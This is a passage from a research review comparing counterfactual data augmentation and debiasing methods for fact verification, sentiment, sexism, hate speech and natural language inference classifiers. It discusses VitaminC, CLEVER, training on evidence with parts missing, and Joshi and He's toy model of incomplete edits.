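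VitaminC can also be used to train a better editor. Schuster and colleagues trained BART to rewrite an outdated sentence so that it agrees with a new claim. Their own classifier labelled 76% of the rewrites as supporting the claim. In a sample checked by crowdworkers, 83% of the rewrites were judged to support the claim, compared with 76% of sentences written by people. The team did not train a fact-checking classifier on the rewrites, so their value as training data is unknown.

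### Correcting for the claim without new text

The team's 2019 remedy reweights the existing FEVER claims instead of adding any. Schuster and colleagues give each training example i an extra weight α⁽ⁱ⁾ and multiply its error during training by 1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾. For every phrase, they calculate the weighted share of each verdict among the claims that contain it. They then choose the weights that minimize

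(the largest of the three shares, summed over all phrases) + λ × (the overall size of the weights).

The first part is smallest when every phrase is equally associated with all three verdicts, and λ keeps the weights from growing too large. Suppose 100 claims contain "did not", of which 80 are refuted, 10 supported and 10 undecided. To even out the shares, the method would have to count each of the 20 supported or undecided claims eight times, so those few claims would strongly influence what the classifier learns.

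That may be one reason reweighting helped BERT so little. ESIM, an older network, gained 3.4 points on the pairs written for the symmetric set and lost 4.8 on FEVER.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, leave the training data alone and correct the verdict afterwards. Their method, CLEVER, trains one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone. To judge a new claim it subtracts the claim-only model's scores from the other model's scores:

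final scores = scores from claim and evidence − α × scores from claim alone,

where α sets how much to subtract. One FEVER claim states that the series *Shadowhunters* did not begin its second season in March 2016. The evidence gives a premiere date of January 2017, so the claim is right. But "did not" pushes both models towards "refutes". Subtracting the claim-only scores removes that push, and "supports" comes out ahead.

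The subtraction has a limit that follows from the formula. Take one claim with two evidence sentences, e₁ supporting it and e₂ refuting it. Let D(e) be the model's score for "supports" minus its score for "refutes" when it reads evidence e, and let d be the same difference for the claim alone. After the subtraction, both verdicts are right only if

D(e₁) > α × d > D(e₂).

The middle term does not depend on the evidence, so it is the same for both sentences. Subtraction can therefore move the threshold between the verdicts, but it cannot make the model respond to a change in the evidence. If D(e₁) and D(e₂) are equal, no value of α makes both verdicts correct. Training on contrasting pairs, however, can make the two scores differ.

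*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, reports that CLEVER was at least 5.85 points more accurate than CrossAug on claims without the shortcut. CLEVER needs no new text, but one of the test sets Xu and colleagues built favours it. That set consists of the FEVER claims that cannot be judged correctly from the claim alone, so a claim-only model's preferred verdict is usually wrong there, and subtracting its scores is almost certain to help. *Causal Walk* (2024), which proposes a rival method, adds that corrections of this kind deal mainly with shallow patterns, such as negation words that go with "refutes", and miss shortcuts spread over several evidence sentences.

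### Training on evidence with parts missing

A classifier that detects when evidence has been reversed may still fail to detect when some is missing. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested this on classifiers trained on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. They automatically deleted whole sentences from the evidence, or phrases such as dates, numbers and clauses that could be removed without making a sentence ungrammatical. They used only test claims that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had all judged correctly with the full evidence. For 3,000 of the shortened versions, three crowdworkers judged whether the remaining text still settled the claim, with good agreement (kappa = 0.81).

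In 1,000 of these cases, all three models classified the shortened evidence as sufficient, and crowdworkers disagreed in 430. When all three models classified the evidence as insufficient, crowdworkers agreed in 972 cases out of 1,000. The models detected missing dates most often, in 63% of cases, and missing adverbial phrases least often, in 21%.

The researchers used that reliability to make training data without annotators. They deleted a phrase from a claim's evidence and, if the other two models both judged the remaining evidence insufficient, added it to the training data labelled "not enough information". They also added the full evidence with an irrelevant sentence attached, keeping its original label, and the irrelevant sentence alone, also labelled "not enough information". The table gives macro F1 in percent, averaged over three runs.

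| Dataset and model | Shortened evidence, before | Shortened evidence, after | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, BERT | 59.5 | 67.2 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| FEVER, RoBERTa | 59.1 | 69.6 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| HoVer, BERT | 58.2 | 75.0 | 80.8 | 81.9 |
| HoVer, RoBERTa | 64.8 | 77.1 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| VitaminC, BERT | 58.5 | 72.9 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| VitaminC, RoBERTa | 69.1 | 75.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 |

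Training on shortened evidence improved results on every dataset, by 7 to 17 points in the table, and slightly raised the ordinary scores. The scores before this training are lower than they would be on a random sample, because the researchers picked a third of the cases from those where all three models had classified the evidence as sufficient.

Training on VitaminC's contrasting pairs gave classifiers only limited help in noticing missing information. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that these pairs teach a classifier which parts of the evidence matter. RoBERTa's score before the extra training supports this, but BERT's does not, because BERT scored about the same on VitaminC as on the other two datasets. Among the phrase deletions that all three models ignored, crowdworkers judged that 49 of 200 mattered for VitaminC, compared with 51 for FEVER and 55 for HoVer. A classifier can learn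 that a changed number reverses a verdict without learning that a missing number leaves it open.

Another test by Atanasova's team illustrates how hard it is to produce insufficient evidence automatically. They replaced each claim's evidence with the most similar evidence from another claim and treated "not enough information" as the correct label. BERT predicted that label for 82% of the FEVER claims but only 70% of the VitaminC ones. In VitaminC, however, the most similar evidence could be the other version of the same Wikipedia sentence, which may well be enough to support or refute the claim. Some of BERT's apparent errors there could therefore be correct.

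### Large language models and changed evidence

In 2021, Schuster and colleagues showed GPT-3, a large language model, six solved examples and then tested it on contrasting evidence. They had limited access to the model and tried only 17 cases. GPT-3 judged 7 of them correctly, while ALBERT trained on VitaminC judged all 17 correctly.

In 8 of its 10 errors, GPT-3 chose "neither" although the evidence was clear. For example, it answered "neither" to a claim that Turner Broadcasting System owned Cartoon Network when the evidence named the Walt Disney Company as the only owner. A model that relied on what it had learned in training would have called the claim true. GPT-3 also judged that Beaverton's population of 86,205 was not fewer than 90,000, and it accepted a claim based on that figure only when the claim repeated the exact number. The researchers rewrote some of the cases to explore GPT-3's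 mistakes, so the sample is unfavourable to it. GPT-3 is also far older than current models.

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues found a related problem when they considered using language models to generate claims. Edited evidence often contradicts common knowledge, and when it did, models such as ChatGPT were more likely to write something irrelevant or produce no claim. They used the smaller T5 models partly for this reason. *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (2024) instead trains a large language model on pairs made with RACE, including the location of each edit, so that the model learns to find where the evidence and the claim disagree.

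Missing evidence may be a bigger problem for newer models than contradicting evidence. The Llama 3 model, for example, kept its verdict on the band Queen after losing its evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites a question-answering study by Joren and colleagues, in which large models answered instead of abstaining when the text they were given was insufficient. Small models often abstained or made errors even when the text was sufficient. The 2026 paper also notes that no system in the second AVeriTeC contest, an automated fact-checking competition, scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. This suggests that the systems rarely gave these verdicts correctly, whatever their accuracy on claims that the evidence settles.

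## Do the results differ from those for sentiment and inference, and why?

Training on edited text affects sentiment, sexism and hate speech classifiers in the same way, lowering their scores on text from the original source and raising them on text from elsewhere. In natural language inference, by contrast, training a strong pretrained model on edited sentence pairs has worked no better on outside data than training it on the same number of ordinary pairs. The gains for the other three tasks vary so much with the classifier and the test data that the existing experiments are not enough to rank the tasks.

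### Three tasks under one procedure

Sen and colleagues ran their 2021 experiment on sentiment as well as on sexism and hate speech. For sentiment, they trained on film reviews collected by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, replacing half of the originals with edited versions, and tested on both film reviews and 2,104 tweets, about half of them positive. With the edits, BERT's macro F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.85 on film reviews and rose from 0.83 to 0.85 on tweets. Logistic regression fell from 0.86 to 0.81 on film reviews and rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on tweets. The table gives the changes for all three tasks, in hundredths of macro F1.

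| Task | BERT, in-domain | BERT, out-of-domain | Logistic regression, in-domain | Logistic regression, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −4 | +2 | −5 | +16 |
| Sexism | −3 | +10 | −7 | +5 |
| Hate speech | −5 | +3 | −20 | +8 |

All six out-of-domain gains are statistically significant. With BERT, sexism gains most and sentiment least, while logistic regression reverses that order. BERT's pretraining covers words like "awful" in many kinds of text, so it started at 0.83 on the sentiment tweets and had little left to gain, whereas logistic regression learned its words only from film reviews.

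The two largest gains came where the classifier trained on originals did very badly on one class. BERT's F1 for sexist posts was only 0.42. Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.71 for positive tweets and, judging by the macro average, about 0.45 for negative ones, which suggests that it labelled too many tweets positive. Training with edits raised the two low scores to 0.77 and about 0.71. A classifier that strongly favours one label can gain many points from a shift in its threshold, so a large gain partly reflects how unbalanced the original classifier was.

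Results for sentiment alone vary as much as results across tasks. In their second study, Kaushik and colleagues compared training on 3,400 original reviews with training on a mix of originals and edits of the same size. The mix gave better results in all 12 comparisons, across four classifiers and three outside sources. BERT gained 3.3 points on Amazon reviews, 2.3 on Yelp reviews and 10.2 on tweets. In the group's first study, BERT had gained only 3.6 points on tweets. The main known change was that the second study balanced the positive and negative examples in the test sets. With Sen's result included, BERT's gain on tweets from the same film-review edits ranges from 2 to 10 points, the same range as between tasks in the table.

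Bae and colleagues provide a second comparison across tasks, using RoBERTa-large. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on sentiment after training on film reviews.

| Training data | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences | Food reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 94.9 | 79.4 | 95.2 | 73.0 |
| Originals and human edits | 92.2 | 88.7 | 94.3 | 80.7 |
| Originals and random word changes | 95.3 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 81.2 |

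For sentiment, human edits raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points on the two sources where the classifier had been weak and lowered it by 1 to 3 points where it was already about 95% accurate. Random word changes did better than human edits on all four sources. For sexism, human edits did better than random changes by 1.5 points. This suggests that human edits taught the sexism classifier something that extra text did not, while much of the gain for sentiment may come from extra, noisier text. However, the differences between human and random changes are small and come from averages of three runs.

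### Inference at equal size and equal cost

Kaushik's group never ran such an equal-size test on outside data for inference, but Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) did in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on three sets: the 1,700 original SNLI pairs that workers had edited, those pairs plus their edits (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They drew the ordinary pairs five times to check that the result did not depend on one sample, and trained 20 models in each round.

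The out-of-domain test set was MNLI, whose premises come from ten sources of text, whereas SNLI's come from picture captions. The median model trained with edits did better on MNLI than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the median model trained on ordinary pairs, so the edits were useful only as additional data.

This may be because edited pairs repeat most of their wording. The set with edits contains about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size and 21,500 in the originals alone. Adding edits improved results over the originals alone and also increased this variety, but adding ordinary pairs increases it more.

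Huang and colleagues also tested the models on examples that target particular weaknesses. The models performed similarly on most of these tests, but on negation the model trained with edits did worse than both of the others, including the one trained on a fifth as much data. The negation test adds the words "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This doesn't change the right answer, but it misleads a model that associates "not" with contradiction.

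Comparing training sets of equal size is fair only if an edit costs as much as a new example. Huang and colleagues did not measure these costs, but relied on other work suggesting that crowdworkers take about as long to edit an example as to write one. On that assumption, they concluded that edits have no obvious value as training data.

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, varied the cost directly, on yes/no questions about a passage. Crowdworkers turned about 4,000 questions into 17,000 by changing up to four words at a time, usually so that the answer changed. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r, then C groups, each consisting of one original and c − 1 edits, cost

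budget = (1 + (c − 1) × r) × C.

If an edit costs a third as much as a new question, a budget that covers 1,500 new questions also covers 750 groups of one new question and three edits, or 3,000 questions in total. If edits and new questions cost the same, that budget covers 375 groups, or 1,500 questions.

In Khashabi and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-large did better with edited questions when an edit cost at most 60% as much as a new question. The gain at that price was about 9% on 339 questions edited by experts and 4.5% on 260 questions from another dataset. When an edit cost as much as a new question, the number of edits per question made no difference on two of the three test sets. They put the real price at about 20 cents for an edit and 60 cents for a new question, so edits were worth buying in their case.

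The cost calculation is less favourable to edits for sexism, because nobody has to write the original tweets. At the prices Samory's team paid, an edited tweet cost about 1.7 times as much as a newly labelled one, far above 0.6. New film reviews cost even less because they come with star ratings. Edits for these tasks have to be better than ordinary examples to justify their price, and there is some evidence that they are for sexism and sentiment.

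### A toy model of incomplete edits

Joshi and He explain the weak results for inference with a simplified model in which a linear regression predicts a label from two kinds of features. Robust features, which correspond roughly to core features, have the same relationship to the label in every dataset, while the relationship of spurious features to the label can change between datasets. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The robust features have mean yμ₁ and the spurious ones have mean yμ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are vectors of length 1, and random noise with variance 1 is added to each feature.

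1. Without edits, the regression can't distinguish the two kinds of features. It gives the robust ones the weights μ₁/3 and the spurious ones μ₂/3. The ideal weights are μ₁/2 and zero.
2. A complete edit shifts all the robust features by −2yμ₁, to where texts with the opposite label lie, and leaves the spurious ones alone. Every spurious pattern now occurs equally with both labels, so it gets no weight, and the regression arrives at the ideal weights.
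3. An incomplete edit shifts only some of the robust features. The others also occur equally with both labels now, so the regression ignores them too, although they would have been useful on new data.

To compare these cases, Joshi and He measure the average squared difference between a classifier's output and the ideal classifier's, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. Without edits this error is 1/6. Let a be the share of the robust signal that the edits touch, measured as the squared length of the edited part of μ₁. After incomplete edits, the error is

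(1 − a) ÷ (2 × (1 + a)).

Editing helps when the edits change more than half of the signal and hurts when they change less. If they change a quarter of it, the error is 0.30, almost twice the error without edits. If they change 80%, the error is about 0.06. Joshi and He put the threshold higher, at about 77%, because their proof treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both depend on the label. Correcting this lowers the threshold but does not change their conclusion.

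Kaushik and colleagues' earlier causal model doesn't conflict with this. It has a single decisive feature, which editing sets completely (a = 1). The disagreement is about how close real edits come to that ideal. One of Kaushik's noise tests supports Joshi and He. When the researchers replaced all the unmarked words in the training reviews with random ones, BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell by 13.6%, compared with 31.4% when they replaced the marked words. The unmarked words therefore seem to have contained some signal that carried over to new data, although random words also disrupt the context BERT relies on.

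### Tests on kinds of edit that the classifier has not seen

Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by form, trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single form, and tested it on each form separately. The table compares its accuracy, in percent and averaged over five random samples of the training data, with that of a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Number changes | Negations | Deletions |
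|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Word swaps | 81.8 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Insertions | 71.1 | 79.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.2 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

Training on one form of edit usually helped most on that same form, as the model predicts. Its more serious prediction is that training on edits can make a classifier worse on other forms than training on ordinary data would. This held only for insertions, which lowered accuracy on negations by 9 points, and the negation test has just 80 examples. On the training sample that Joshi and He discuss in most detail, word swaps also lowered accuracy on insertions by 6 points, but this effect disappeared when they averaged over several samples. In the same experiment on yes/no questions, training on word swaps improved accuracy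 on every form of edit.

The benefit of varied edits seems clearer on outside data. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs and added one form of edit at a time, and accuracy on MNLI rose with each added form. Increasing the amount of edited data did not have the same effect. Edits beat ordinary pairs only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, and ordinary pairs did better above that size. This could explain why Huang and colleagues found no advantage with 8,300 pairs.

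Counterfactual edits also helped less with a stronger pretrained model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edits and 59.7% with ordinary pairs, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Joshi and He suggest that stronger models can already learn the rarer useful patterns from ordinary data.

### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

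Editing can also strengthen a shortcut instead of removing it. Joshi and He found that most of the original pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions, and that the edits raised that share. A model trained with edits scored 49.6% on the "false is not true" test, compared with 57.5% for one trained on ordinary pairs. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3% respectively. The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and hypotheses that repeat the premise's words.

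The sexism edits had a similar effect on gender words. In both cases, many editors changed the label in the same quick way, so the words they added or removed became better predictors of it. However, relying more on gender words still helps a classifier find sexist posts, because sexism always concerns sex or gender, whereas a contradiction doesn't need a negation word.

Recent work on inference avoids this problem by editing only the premise. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found the word pairs in SNLI hypotheses that best predict the label, such as "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions. The language model gpt-5-mini rewrote the premises of examples containing these phrases, and two language models had to approve each rewrite. As with the fixed claims in VitaminC, each phrase now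 occurs equally often with two opposing labels.

Román Jaimes first trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, on all of SNLI. He then continued training on 14,631 originals, their edits and an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, which he redrew in every pass to preserve accuracy on such examples. The model classified both versions correctly in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. However, the same procedure produced the training edits and the 468 test edits, so part of the gain may come from the classifier learning patterns specific to gpt-5-mini's edits.

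### Whether incomplete edits explain the harmful-language results

If incomplete edits are the problem, a varied set of edits should do better than a uniform one. The hate speech results fit this explanation, since a mixture of edit types worked best. The sexism results are harder to explain this way, because construct-driven edits, which all change a gender word, worked best.

Neither result is a strong test, because Sen and colleagues used few edits in these experiments. Extending the toy model, if edits make up a share p of a training set with equally common labels, the difference between the two classes in any unedited feature shrinks to 1 − 2p of its original size, whether the edits go in one direction or both. When half the data are edits, as in the main experiments on sentiment and hate speech, the difference disappears. In the main sexism experiment, where a quarter are edits, half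 of it remains. In the experiments on types of edit, edits made up 10% to 20% of the data, so 60% to 80% of the difference remains and a classifier can still learn from words the editors left unchanged.

An additional experiment by Joshi and He is consistent with this calculation. They trained RoBERTa on 7,000 inference pairs, 10% of which were edits of one form. On forms of edit it had not seen, this model was never more than 1.5 points worse than a model trained on ordinary pairs. When edits are such a small share of the training data, their variety should make little difference, so the mixture's advantage for hate speech may have another cause.

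Other features of the sexism data, such as the small number of construct-agnostic edits, could also explain why construct-driven edits worked better. Sen sorts edits by which words change, while Joshi and He sort them by the form of the change, so edits to gender words may still vary in form. For example, replacing "Females" with "AI" is a word swap, and dropping "women" is a deletion.

In the toy model, editing one group of features is also enough if that group carries more than half of the robust signal. This condition would hold for sexism if gender words were most of what makes a post recognizably sexist. But wrongful flags increased after training on the sexism edits, which is evidence against that explanation.

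### Other differences between the experiments

The four tasks differ in much more than their subject. The table lists differences that could each affect the size of the gain.

| | Sentiment | Inference | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits replace originals or add to them | Replace | Both tested | Replace | Replace; added with new originals by Vidgen's team |
| Direction of edits | Both ways | To each other label | Sexist to harmless only | Both ways |
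| Share of edits in training | 50% | 80% in Huang's test | 25% | 50% |
| Originals available | 1,707 | about 1,700 | 2,854 | 12,291 |
| Outside test data | Reviews and tweets | Text from ten sources | Social media posts | Tweets about immigrants and women |
| Outside score without edits | F1 of 0.83 | 74% accuracy | F1 of 0.56 | F1 of 0.63 |
| Editors | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | Trained annotators |

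The scores are for BERT, except for inference, which uses RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI. Augmentation may look successful for sexism and unsuccessful for inference partly because a classifier that scores 0.56 has more room to improve than one that is already fairly accurate. Weak baselines can't be the whole reason, because logistic regression started near chance on both sexism and hate speech and gained only 5 and 8 points, while on sentiment it started higher and gained 16.

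Whether edits replace originals or add to them matters at least as much, as Huang and colleagues found for inference. The same is true for hate speech, where adding a round of edits and new originals improved results by about 14 points, while replacing originals with edits improved them by 3.

The inference data also have an unusual ratio of edits to originals, with four edited versions of each original pair, two for each of the other labels. A word that none of the editors changed therefore appears once with the original label and twice with each of the others, so the edits slightly reverse its link with the label instead of only cancelling it. Joshi and He's experiments on single types of edit used equal numbers of originals and edits, which avoids this.

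The effect of training size is harder to judge. For inference, edits stopped helping beyond 2,000 examples, yet they helped for hate speech, where the dataset is far larger. However, annotators invented the original hate speech sentences to fool a classifier, so more of them may teach a classifier little about real tweets. Ordinary SNLI pairs prepare a classifier better for MNLI, because in both datasets crowdworkers wrote hypotheses for a given premise.

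The distance between the training and test data also matters because, as Kaushik and colleagues point out, accidental patterns sometimes hold on new data. A link between genre and opinion in book reviews may be useless for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks, where a classifier that ignores it would be less accurate. This may be why human edits lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on Yelp and food reviews. For sexism and hate speech, the outside data also use somewhat different definitions of the label, so even a classifier that had learned the training definition perfectly would lose accuracy.

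Whether human or machine-written edits work better seems to depend on the task. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that machine-written edits of film reviews, which change more of the text than human edits, led to higher accuracy on most outside sentiment data. Human edits did better only on test sets that people had also edited. *CREST* (2023) reports that a small number of machine-written edits, equal to 4% of the IMDb data, helped more than human edits. Accuracy on outside data began to fall when the share reached 85%, but rose again when the whole training set was edited. For hate speech, however, human edits worked better than ChatGPT's, perhaps because ChatGPT sometimes refused the task.

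*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (January 2026) extends the positive results to topic classification, where machine-written edits in several languages generally made classifiers more robust. However, it measures robustness by accuracy on texts that people had edited, which favours training on edits of any kind.
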